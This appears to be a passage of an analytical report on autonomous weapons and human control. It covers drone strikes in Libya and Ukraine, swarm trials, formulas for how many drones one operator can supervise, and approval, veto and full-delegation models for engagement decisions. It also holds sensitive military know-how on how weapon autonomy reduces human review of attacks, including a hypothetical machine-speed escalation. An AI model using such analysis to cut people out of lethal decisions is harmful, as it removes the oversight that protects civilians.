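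However, the panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" describes a weapon that looks for its own target, and Kallenborn thought the report heavily implied that machine learning was involved. The manufacturer denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. But the company's own publicity had described machine-learning software that responds to vehicles and people, so the denial isn't decisive either.

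It is unknown whether a person chose the targets in Libya, and examining the wreckage may never reveal the answer. Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 would look exactly the same in autonomous use as under manual control. An investigator would need the drone's software settings or records, and the published passage cites neither.

### Ukraine's drones

People chose the targets in most of the Ukrainian attacks for which good evidence exists. CSIS concluded in 2025 that engagement decisions remained "squarely in the human domain" and that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. AI-guided drones were also a small minority then. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, a year in which it built nearly 2 million drones in all. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that Ukraine wanted to raise the AI-guided share of its drone purchases from 0.5% to at least half in 2025,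 but most of those drones would only finish attacks that a pilot had started.

The Hornet, an American-designed loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres, is harder to classify. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but this doesn't show how much autonomy its operators allow. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* found the software's precise role very difficult to establish.

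Practice probably varies. Operators choose the target when they send a Hornet to a fuel depot, but they may leave that choice to the weapon when they send it along a road to look for lorries. There have been more than 10,000 launches, so if even a small share were of the second kind, this would be the largest known use of weapons that choose their own targets. No public count separates the two kinds of launch.

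Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reported no known deaths from these test attacks.

Ukrainian forces have also used small swarms. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, typically with three drones. A human operator still assigned the zone and ordered the attack, and the drones then coordinated which would drop its bomb and when. Earlier that year, CSIS had found only small experiments and no fully developed swarm.

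### Russia's drones and the Zaporizhzhia strike

Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a munition that reportedly chooses its own targets, near Pokrovsk in October 2025. It also reports that in 2026 Russia introduced the Geran-4, which detects and strikes targets on its own.

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone called a Molniya killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) describes the strike in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, drawing on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. The drone was heading for a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded. It had a camera and a commercial minicomputer but no antenna, so nobody could have steered it or called it off. The makers had not encrypted the computer,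 so investigators could see which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise, including propane tanks.

According to this account, people chose the petrol station, and the drone chose what to hit when it got there, most likely one of the station's tanks. News reports called it fully autonomous. Under the American definitions, its category is less certain. A commander who picks one petrol station has arguably selected an individual target, or at least a "specific target group" consisting of its tanks, and the weapon would then count as semi-autonomous. If the software would have attacked similar tanks anywhere along its route, the weapon was autonomous. The published findings don't show which was the case. The definitions are missing something important, because they might put this drone in the same category as an ordinary guided missile even though nobody could see what it was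 about to hit or stop it.

The evidence comes from one side of the war, but it is better than the evidence from Libya. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two similar drones, and Nvidia, which makes them, confirmed the model. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The strike also shows that limits achieve little if the people who set them choose badly. Local officials said Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects, so better recognition software would have made the attack more accurate but no more lawful.

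A few months earlier, Euromaidan Press had concluded from more than a dozen interviews that fully autonomous weapons didn't exist yet. The disagreement is partly about definitions. The developers it interviewed had in mind a weapon that could reliably search open country and pick out military targets, which is much harder than recognising a tank at a known petrol station. Walrus told the same outlet that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, likewise judged in September that a battlefield dominated by such drones had not arrived, but thought hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years.

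Official statements will not help much in tracking this. Both governments say a commander makes the final choice when their battle-management software proposes an attack. Marina Miron, who studies military AI at King's College London, said it is "impossible to find out" how far this is true, according to *Attacks will be fully autonomous* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by Dominican Republic Post.

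### American and Chinese swarm trials

American trials have shown that machines can coordinate, but provide little evidence of how well they choose real targets. In October 2016 three Navy F/A-18s released 103 Perdix drones, each small enough to hold in one hand, over a test range in California. The Pentagon reported that the drones made decisions collectively, without a leader, and adjusted their formation. The drones carried no weapons, and the trial did not test target selection.

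In a more recent trial that came closer to an attack, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had four uncrewed ground vehicles detect, track and engage simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. People had placed the threats, and a mistake would have hurt nobody. Such a trial can show whether the vehicles divide the work sensibly, but testing how well they choose targets would also require civilians, decoys and an opponent trying to fool them.

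The US military is preparing to use more such machines. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a memo two months later set deadlines for establishing it. The plan for a new command does not show whether people or weapons will choose the targets. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive weapon that chooses its own targets, but it also found no official statement that the country had not done so.

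China has published less. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and in 2020 it released footage of a truck launching drones from a bank of tubes. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* notes that China also showed AI-powered drones at its September 2025 parade. The truck footage shows that the drones can be launched quickly and in large numbers, but not whether they share out tasks afterwards or whether a soldier or the software would choose their targets.

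## How many machines one person can direct

A force that launches a hundred drones has to decide how many people will direct them. Engineers estimate *fan-out*, the number of machines one person can direct, from two lengths of time that they originally worked out for ground robots. *Neglect time* is how long a machine keeps working acceptably with nobody attending to it. *Interaction time* is how long a person takes to understand what a machine needs and give it new instructions.

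### The formula and what it leaves out

The usual formula is:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a drone can search for 60 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and each instruction takes 15 seconds to give. After instructing one drone, the person has time for four others before the first needs attention again. The fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1, or five machines.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses this form. An earlier version, in Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, adds the two times and divides by the interaction time, which gives the same answer (75 ÷ 15 = 5). Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses "activity time" instead. If that runs from the start of one interaction to the start of the next, it is 75 seconds here and the result is again five.

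Five is the maximum that Crandall and colleagues derive for identical machines doing separate jobs, and directing that many would keep the person busy all the time. Research cited by Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, found that operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, each drone takes up 15 of every 75 seconds, or 20% of the person's time, so three drones (60%) stay under the 70% threshold and four (80%) exceed it. A fighter pilot who could spare a third of their attention would have time to direct one drone.

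The formula also assumes that the person notices at once when a machine needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the interaction time before dividing. If each interaction also involves ten seconds of waiting and reorientation, the fan-out is 60 ÷ (15 + 10) + 1, or 3.4, so one person can direct three machines. The table shows what happens if designers then improve the drone or the controls.

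| Invented case | Fan-out with no waiting | Fan-out with 10 seconds of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time 60 seconds, interaction time 15 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Neglect time doubled to 120 seconds | 9 | 5.8 |
| Interaction time halved to 7.5 seconds | 9 | 4.4 |

The two improvements help equally when there is no waiting, but with waiting, a drone that needs less attention helps more than a faster control panel, because the panel doesn't shorten the ten-second wait. The waiting would probably grow with the fleet. Olsen and Goodrich expected people to take longer to choose the next robot and recall its situation as the number of robots rose. They thought this recall was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were.

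Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting time in a simulation. Twelve people, nine of them officers or cadets, each supervised four armed drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew their routes by themselves, and the operators changed plans when something unexpected happened. The predicted fan-out was 36% to 67% lower when it included waiting time, depending on which of four planning displays people used.

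Most of the lost time came from people not realising that a drone needed them. They left drones circling after forgetting to order an attack, or let them fly into danger. One display predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but its users focused so much on perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Even in the most automated version, where the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, the predicted fan-out fell by 36%. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are weak evidence, but the mistakes themselves are plausible.

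Measured values are rare outside the laboratory. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising inspection drones, estimated from pilot studies that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Manual takeover after a collision warning or the loss of satellite positioning took about 38 seconds. If every interaction took that long, one person could direct about seven drones. The main test used fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

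A high fan-out is not very useful by itself because, as Olsen and Goodrich point out, designers can lengthen a robot's neglect time just by slowing it down. Adding machines can also stop helping before the operator is overloaded. Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013), in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, reviewed earlier research and modelled a pattern in which each extra vehicle adds less to the mission's output than the one before, until adding another reduces it.

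### Calling plays instead of steering vehicles

One person can direct far more machines by instructing them as a group. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) borrows the idea of a sports team's playbook. A *play* is a named group tactic, such as searching a building from all sides. The person calls the play, and software assigns the machines their parts. The person can accept the standard version or adjust it, for example by keeping two drones back or starting with the north wall.

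Suppose a person takes 25 seconds to call and adjust a play, compared with 15 to give one drone an order, and each play occupies five drones for 60 seconds. The person can then keep three groups going (60 ÷ 25 + 1 = 3.4), or 15 drones, and each drone takes five seconds of interaction. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for commanding offensive swarms, also argues that effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they work independently, and that sharing one command among many reduces it. It cites earlier work that put one operator's capacity at eight to twelve robots.

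The saving lasts only while the drones act as a group. A drone that gets stuck behind a power line needs individual help, which the play does not provide. If each drone needs 15 seconds of this help every ten minutes, 15 drones produce a request every 40 seconds. Forty drones produce one every 15 seconds, which takes all of the person's time, however good the plays are.

Plays also make it harder to predict what any one machine will do. Miller and Parasuraman describe a trade-off in which specifying less reduces a person's work but leaves more of the outcome to the automation. That may be fine when the automation decides which drone searches which wall, but it matters more when it decides which vehicle to attack.

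### The OFFSET field exercise

The best field data on one person directing a very large group of robots comes from the last exercise of DARPA's OFFSET swarm programme, held in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) reported on one of the two teams in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and concluded that one person can.

The swarm combined small ground robots and multirotor drones, most costing less than $4,000. The commander worked in a virtual-reality headset inside a building, out of sight of the vehicles, and moved around a three-dimensional model of the training town. Before a mission the team prepared a plan in phases, which the commander could start with a few actions. After that the commander issued "tactics", which worked like plays. The commander could order a survey of a building without naming any vehicles,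 and a program called the dispatcher would pick suitable ones nearby.

Two people took turns as commander. The researchers collected data on 12 shifts lasting 1 to 3.5 hours, including four that used only simulated vehicles because of rain. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks estimated workload from these signals every five seconds, on a scale of about 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload.

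Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) reached the overload threshold. They fell in eight of the 12 shifts. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The number of vehicles poorly predicted when overload happened, as a selection of the shifts shows.

| Shift, November 2021 | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 11th, 18:00 | Up to 93 simulated | None |
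| 16th, 10:00 | 91 real, later 30 simulated as well | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | Up to 118 real or 125 simulated, at different times | 6.1% |
| 18th, 13:30, two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | None for the one commander measured |

The longest overload came on the 17th, when the commander was trying to issue orders over a radio network that kept failing. On the 16th, important visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. In those first 35 minutes, 16% of the workload estimates were in overload, compared with about 5% afterwards. Both commanders also said that picking vehicles by hand raised their workload. One had to do so to avoid launching real drones near the safety crew when only simulated ones were supposed to fly. This is good evidence for plays, since the work became hard when the commander couldn't leave the choice of vehicles to the dispatcher.

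The headline figure of 100 needs qualifying because the 103 different vehicles one commander used over the shift on the 16th included simulated ones. In the first 35 minutes, when all the vehicles were real, the commander used 74, and they were not all active at once. More real vehicles took part on the 18th, when two commanders shared the town. The commander whose workload the team measured found sharing easier, but the other felt busier, partly from having to keep a colleague informed.

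The workload estimates are also uncertain in both directions. Stress raises heart rate, so the method probably overstated physical effort on the most tense days. But the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Watching a hundred vehicles is largely visual work, so they did not measure the part of the workload most likely to rise with the size of the swarm.

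Both commanders had worked on the project for four years and helped develop the system. Other people changed batteries, monitored safety and ran the dispatcher. An ordinary soldier with a few weeks of training might manage fewer vehicles, and an army would need many people to support that soldier.

The biggest task the commander was spared was judging targets. Printed tags, similar to the square codes on parcels, stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives. A vehicle read the tag, software looked up its meaning, and an icon appeared on the commander's map. The commander could send vehicles to "neutralise" an enemy over a short-range radio link, but never had to work out from a blurred picture whether someone was a fighter or a civilian. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the vehicles often lost contact.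 Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition software would make more mistakes, and that checking them could add to the commander's work.

### Trials and voice control in 2025 and 2026

The numbers publicly reported from recent combat and flight tests are much smaller. The Ukrainian unit using Swarmer's software in 2025 typically flew three drones together, and crews in American and Australian tests of uncrewed jets each directed one or two real jets.

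More companies and armies are now trying to increase the number of machines one person can direct. By June 2026 the French company Thales had begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let one operator direct a group of drones, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics said it had demonstrated one operator controlling several aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*.

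The US Army is testing swarms of small ground robots that ride into battle on a Bradley, an armoured troop carrier (Trevithick, 2026, *Bradley Fighting Vehicle Lugging Load Of Swarming Ground Drones*). If the Bradley's own crew had to direct the robots, they would be doing so on top of another job, like a fighter pilot directing drones. In August, soldiers at Fort Bragg tried using uncrewed systems to breach obstacles (Oliverio, 2026, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*). A live-fire demonstration in Germany, reported in November, combined coordinated drone strikes with ground robots and existing missiles (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*). Trials like these can show that the machines are useful together, but measuring fan-out would also require counting the operators and adding machines until performance dropped.

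The most ambitious American effort is a prize challenge worth up to $100 million, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and its partners opened in January 2026. The challenge is to build an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that would turn a commander's speech, text or touch into orders for a mixed fleet of machines (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wanted people to command in plain language and "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". In November the Pentagon said that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results when the challenge ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

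Language models are one way to build such an intermediary. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes research in which a person would tell a supervising AI agent what they intend, and the agent would write the tasks, assign roles and coordinate a team of underwater vehicles. According to the article, products such as Anduril's Lattice and Shield AI's Hivemind already do part of this, though not mainly through plain language.

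How much this could raise fan-out depends on which part of the interaction it shortens. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as a command. Speech mainly speeds up the last step, and they thought physical effort was rarely the main demand on the operator even in that step. A language model could also do some of the planning, which would save more time. But an order such as "search the north side" has several possible meanings, and checking the model's interpretation would use up some of the time saved.

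Understanding the situation is harder to speed up safely than giving orders. A model could summarise what forty vehicles are doing in two sentences, but the commander might not be able to tell what the summary left out. Donovan also said that the human must keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". A system could make giving orders much faster without meeting this more difficult requirement.

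A simpler improvement is to give operators one controller that works with several types of machine, so they don't have to switch between control panels. The Air Force, Army, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command are all looking for such controllers, according to Shephard's *US military seeks common controllers for drones and robotic systems*. This should reduce the time an operator spends adjusting to each new vehicle, although the operator would still have to remember what each one can do.

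### Moving a hundred machines and judging a hundred attacks

One order can send fifty drones to search a town, because a drone that takes the wrong street usually does no harm and can turn back. Decisions to attack are harder to group, because each target has different surroundings and a different chance of having been misidentified. Plays, which direct many drones with one order, therefore save the operator little work in deciding what to attack.

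Suppose one person directs 100 armed drones, and each reports a possible target every half hour. That makes 200 reports an hour, or one every 18 seconds. If judging a report properly takes two minutes, the person can judge 30 an hour while doing nothing else. That is enough for 15 drones, even if the same person could easily move all 100 around the town.

If the operator must approve each attack, the other 170 reports wait, and the drones lose targets or run out of battery. That will tempt commanders to shorten the two-minute review. If attacks instead go ahead unless the operator vetoes them within 30 seconds, the window that Cummings and Mitchell tested, no target gets a two-minute review. An operator who spent the whole window on each report could examine at most 120 an hour, and the other 80 attacks would go ahead unreviewed.

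An army can add people, but if it divides the work as Scharre suggested, it would need seven people in this example for the approvals alone. A swarm with one commander and seven reviewers still has far more machines than people, but far fewer than a hundred machines per person. The reviewers would also need good pictures from the drones, which the OFFSET team could not reliably get.

The number of judgements a person must make depends more on the targets than on the machines. Ten drones attacking one isolated column of tanks may need a single decision, while one drone carrying ten small bombs may need ten. A pilot directing the same number of loyal wingmen can therefore face few judgements on one mission and many on the next.

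Under full delegation, the commander no longer makes the individual judgements or receives the 200 reports, so the number of drones one person can direct rises towards the number that person can move. The commander's remaining work is to set the limits before launch and deal with drones that get stuck, break down or lose contact.

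## How each model changes the speed of decisions

An army can deal with a queue of possible targets by adding reviewers, provided the decisions can wait. When a missile is incoming, the defenders have to do everything in the seconds before it hits, and a person can decide only in the time the rest of the engagement leaves.

### Where the time goes

The time from detection to impact has five parts. Sensors detect the target, computers turn the signals into a labelled track, a link carries the track to whoever needs it, a person decides, and a weapon flies to the target. The table compares each model with a crew doing the same job without automation.

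| Part | Loyal wingman | Supervised partner | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Starts sooner if the drone flies ahead | Unchanged | Starts sooner if the weapon is already waiting near the target |
| Processing | Shorter, through software | Shorter, through software | Shorter, through software |
| Communication | Longer, because the drone must report to the pilot and get an answer | Needs an answer under approval, but only a refusal under veto | None needed after launch |
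| Human decision | Unchanged | Unchanged under approval, capped under veto | Takes place before the mission |
| Weapon flight | Shorter if the drone is nearer the target | Unchanged | Shorter if the weapon is already near |

Software speeds up processing under all three models, and placing a sensor or weapon closer to the enemy saves time whether a person or a machine decides. The division of authority between them affects only the time spent on communication and human decisions.

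### A worked case with forty seconds

In this invented case, a ship's radar detects a missile 12 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, so it will hit in 40 seconds. The ship's computer takes 8 seconds to form a track, label it and put it on an operator's screen, and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach the missile. That leaves 17 seconds for human decisions (40 − 8 − 15). If each decision takes 10 seconds, one operator has time to approve only one interception.

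If two missiles arrive together, the operator can't approve both interceptions in time. The second approval would come 28 seconds after detection, but the interceptor has to launch within 25 seconds. The next table shows what happens to the two missiles under each arrangement, assuming that every interceptor hits.

| Arrangement | Interceptors launched | Missiles stopped | Launches a person checks first |
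|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | One, at 18 seconds | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Veto, with a 10-second window | Two, at 18 seconds | 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Full delegation | Two, at 8 seconds | 2 | 0 of 2 |

The veto model stops both missiles because the two countdowns run at the same time, but the operator can study only one track before the launch. An abort control, such as Patriot has, helps a good deal. The operator can study the second track during the first 10 seconds of the interceptors' flight and, if that target turns out to be friendly, destroy the interceptor heading for it before it kills the aircrew.

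Full delegation is ten seconds faster than the other two models. If an interceptor launched at 8 seconds misses at 23 seconds, the computer has two seconds to detect the miss and fire again, which is too little time for any human operator.

The lost checks matter more the more often the computer's label is wrong. Suppose the ship has 100 such alarms, each with two tracks the computer has labelled as missiles, and a 10-second check catches half of the wrong labels.

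| Arrangement | 1 track in 10 is friendly | 9 tracks in 10 are friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 5 friendly aircraft hit, 90 missiles let through | 45 friendly aircraft hit, 10 missiles let through |
| Veto | 15 friendly aircraft hit, none let through | 135 friendly aircraft hit, none let through |
| Full delegation | 20 friendly aircraft hit, none let through | 180 friendly aircraft hit, none let through |

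In a real barrage, requiring approval rather than allowing a veto saves ten friendly aircraft but lets 90 missiles through, which no captain would accept. In crowded airspace with few enemies, it saves 90 friendly aircraft and lets ten missiles through. The best arrangement can therefore change within a day, even with the same equipment.

The operator gets only the time left after processing and flight, so small changes elsewhere affect that time a lot. If the computer took 4 seconds instead of 8, the operator would have 21 seconds and could approve both shots. If the radar detected the missiles at 24 kilometres, the operator would have 57 seconds, enough for five decisions. A missile at 450 metres a second would leave less than 4 seconds, too few for a human decision but enough for an automatic launch. Above about 520 metres a second, even full delegation would fail, because processing and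 flight would take all the available time.

A loyal wingman can give people more time to decide by carrying a sensor forward. If an uncrewed aircraft with the same radar flew 6 kilometres ahead of the ship, it would detect the missile 20 seconds sooner. If sending the track back took 4 seconds, the ship's operator would have 33 seconds, enough to approve three interceptions. A fighter pilot who could spare only a third of their attention would have the equivalent of 11 seconds, enough to approve one.

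### When the attackers are slow but numerous

Palmer describes a longer chain in *Accelerating Decision-Making Through Human-Machine Teaming*, an essay that won a US Air Force doctrine contest in 2024. In American air defence, one authority identifies a track, another commits an aircraft or missile against it, and a third permits the engagement. If each took 10 seconds, the ship in the worked case would get permission to fire 38 seconds after detection, 13 seconds too late to launch its interceptor. Palmer imagines an enemy exploiting this by flying many drones at once in different parts of the theatre, so that the same few people have to follow several engagements.

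He argues that passing authority down to regional commanders only moves the bottleneck to the next person. This is partly right. Adding people doesn't speed up any single decision, but it allows more decisions at once, which may be enough against slow attackers. A drone at 50 metres a second takes four minutes to cover 12 kilometres. With the same processing and interceptor times, one operator could approve 21 shots before it arrived, and two could approve 42. However, an enemy can probably buy drones faster than an air force can train operators.

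Palmer's solution is to let commanders switch between approval, veto and no human involvement as the threat changes. They would announce the choice in written instructions beforehand or by voice during an attack. In his example, a commander facing a swarm switches to veto. This avoids a queue of approvals without giving blanket permission to fire at every drone. The flexibility suits the figures in the worked case, but everyone has to know which mode is in force, and one officer may not have known in the second Patriot shootdown of 2003.

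### Machine speed in air combat tests

Air combat gives the most direct comparison between the reactions of programs and people. In August 2020, DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI programs flying simulated F-16s. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

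Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* attributed part of the program's win to speed, because it could adjust its flight at a "nanosecond level". Aviation Today (2020) reported that the program also had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in real combat. It also ignored the training rules that shape a pilot's habits, such as not passing within 500 feet of another aircraft. The pilot lasted longer in each round as he tried to learn the program's methods, but he never hit it. The score doesn't show how much of the margin came from speed alone.

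Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, called the simulation a "limited environment". He estimated that even a perfect program would need about ten years to reach a combat jet such as an F-15 or F-16.

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that an AI program can fly while a safety pilot sits in the cockpit. Its first live flights differed somewhat from the simulations but revealed no major problems, according to DARPA (2023). In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed a jet covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. Officials declined to give Breaking Defense specific results. The flights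 are good evidence that a program can react fast enough to fly safely near another jet, but they don't establish whether it fights better than a pilot.

Developers have since tested AI in fights at longer range. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, a Swedish Gripen E fighter made three flights with Centaur, an AI program from the German company Helsing. On the third flight, it faced a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire simulated missiles, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). In some runs, the testers cut off command-and-control data to see how well the program performed without it. Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and executive at Saab, which makes the Gripen, said afterwards that it was "not a given" that a pilot would beat an opponent with AI support. Wandt had a commercial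 interest in promoting the aircraft, and Saab's account did not include a score.

Centaur's pilot still had to act on the cue, so the system relied on human approval. It sped up the flying and the calculation but left the decision to the pilot. At long range, waiting for the pilot adds little delay. A missile that averages 1,000 metres a second needs a minute to cover 60 kilometres, so a pilot who takes 5 seconds to respond to the cue adds only 8% to the total. In a gun fight, a shell crosses 500 metres in about half a second, so reaction time makes up most of the total. Fast reflexes therefore mattered much more in AlphaDogfight than they would in most fights with long-range missiles, where the skill lies in planning several moves ahead.

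Several results from 2026 go further:

- In April, AI programs flying the X-62A used a real infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, described the tests, which partly answer the complaint that AlphaDogfight gave its program perfect information.
- By July, an AI program was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The pilot can take over with one switch. DARPA (2026) quoted its outgoing programme manager as saying that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.
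- In September, Dassault said it had flight-tested two AI algorithms on its Rafale fighter, according to Shephard's *Rafale AI trials highlight shift towards operational fighter testbeds*. The same month, Helsing said that Centaur had beaten human pilots several times in simulated combat. The first flight of the uncrewed jet it is meant for, the CA-1 Europa, is due in 2027, according to n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026).
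- At the end of October, Saab said that AI programs of its own, which it had flown on the Gripen E for about two years, were ready for operational use. The Swedish air force still has to work out how to use them, which could take months or several years, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026).

According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI now routinely flies mock dogfights within visual range, and DARPA's next step is combat beyond visual range.

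The larger gain may be in how fast the programs learn. AIN reported that a new Swedish computing centre lets Saab run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time its older processors took to run it 1,200 times. An air force could retrain its programs soon after meeting a new enemy tactic, whereas pilots would need weeks of practice. But a program trained in simulation can learn only what the simulator contains, and in the first X-62A flights the real aircraft behaved somewhat differently than it had in simulation.

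### Where speed matters less

Most strikes on buildings don't have to be decided within seconds. A planned strike might take eight hours: one to find the target, three to check it against newer imagery, one for legal review, two for a commander's approval and one for the flight. If software finds the target in one minute, the total falls to seven hours and one minute, a saving of 12%. To save much more, the commander has to shorten or skip checks. The same software can also find 60 targets in the hour that used to produce one, and all 60 need review by the same analysts and lawyers, so faster targeting mainly lengthens their queue.

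Some targets leave time for a person to look at the picture but not for the full review. A mobile launcher, for example, may drive off twenty minutes after a drone spots it. People can prepare for such cases by mapping the nearby schools and hospitals and agreeing on what they would accept as proof of a target's identity.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, accept that human judgement causes delay, but argue that the delay "can allow for more accurate discernment". They would give machines more freedom in gathering and sorting intelligence, but require immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets. Their argument is persuasive for planned strikes, where an extra hour rarely does much harm and may give people time to notice that a target has changed. In the ship example, the delay would let the second missile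 through. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, argue instead that teams of people and machines need a degree of autonomy when time is short.

Palmer generally wants less human involvement but would keep commanders in the loop for strategic attacks, covert operations and high-value targets. Mistakes in those cases can have political consequences far beyond the battlefield, and there is usually time for a commander to decide.

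### The decision loop and the value of being right

Much of the military case for speed comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and strategist. He described combat as a loop in which each side observes the situation, orients itself by interpreting what it sees, decides and acts. The action changes the situation, and the loop begins again. A side that completes the loop faster can change the situation again before its opponent has responded to the last change, so the opponent keeps reacting to a situation that no longer exists. A simple example is a fighter aircraft that turns more tightly than its pursuer.

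Palmer concludes from this that human decision time will always limit the speed of the loop across a whole campaign, and that the Air Force should shrink the human role "whenever possible". The usual objection is that a faster wrong decision gains nothing. Most of the damage happens during orientation, because an error there makes both the decision and the shot wrong, however quick they are. The crew of the Vincennes had the right data but still concluded that a climbing airliner was diving at them, and going through the loop faster with the same mistaken belief would only have made them fire sooner.

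Deciding faster than the sensors update also brings little benefit. If a radar updates a track every four seconds, a program that decides ten times a second evaluates the same information forty times between updates. Waiting for another update may be better than acting immediately, as it probably would have been in the Tornado shootdown.

The best answer to the objection is that a fast machine can wait. In the worked case, a delegated system does not have to fire at 8 seconds. It could keep tracking until the 25th second and take in four more radar updates. Waiting would remove the chance of a second shot, so the designers have to weigh better identification against being able to fire again after a miss. But extra updates help only with errors that new radar data can correct. If the program has no information that a friendly jet's IFF equipment has failed, it will make the same misidentification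 and assign it a higher confidence.

Palmer also cites a 2005 chess tournament in which average players with average computers won by working well with the machines. The example supports his argument for teaming better than his argument for removing people, because the winners kept a human in every decision. It also comes from a game in which both sides can see all the pieces. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, which suggests that the best division of work may not last long.

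### Escalation at machine speed

If both sides delegate decisions to act faster, a clash could escalate before anyone can stop it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes fears of such "flash wars". The term recalls the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour while automated trading programs reacted to one another. No authority can halt two armies the way a stock exchange can suspend trading.

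In one hypothetical case, two countries' uncrewed patrols meet over disputed water and one drone turns sharply. The other side's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack and begins jamming. The first side's drones, whose limits allow self-defence, treat the jamming as hostile and fire at its source. If each response takes two seconds, the first missile leaves four seconds after the turn. Every machine has stayed within its limits, and nobody has had time to tell either commander. Requiring human approval to fire would break this chain before the missile launch. A veto would break it only if the operator could work out what the turn had meant before the veto window closed.

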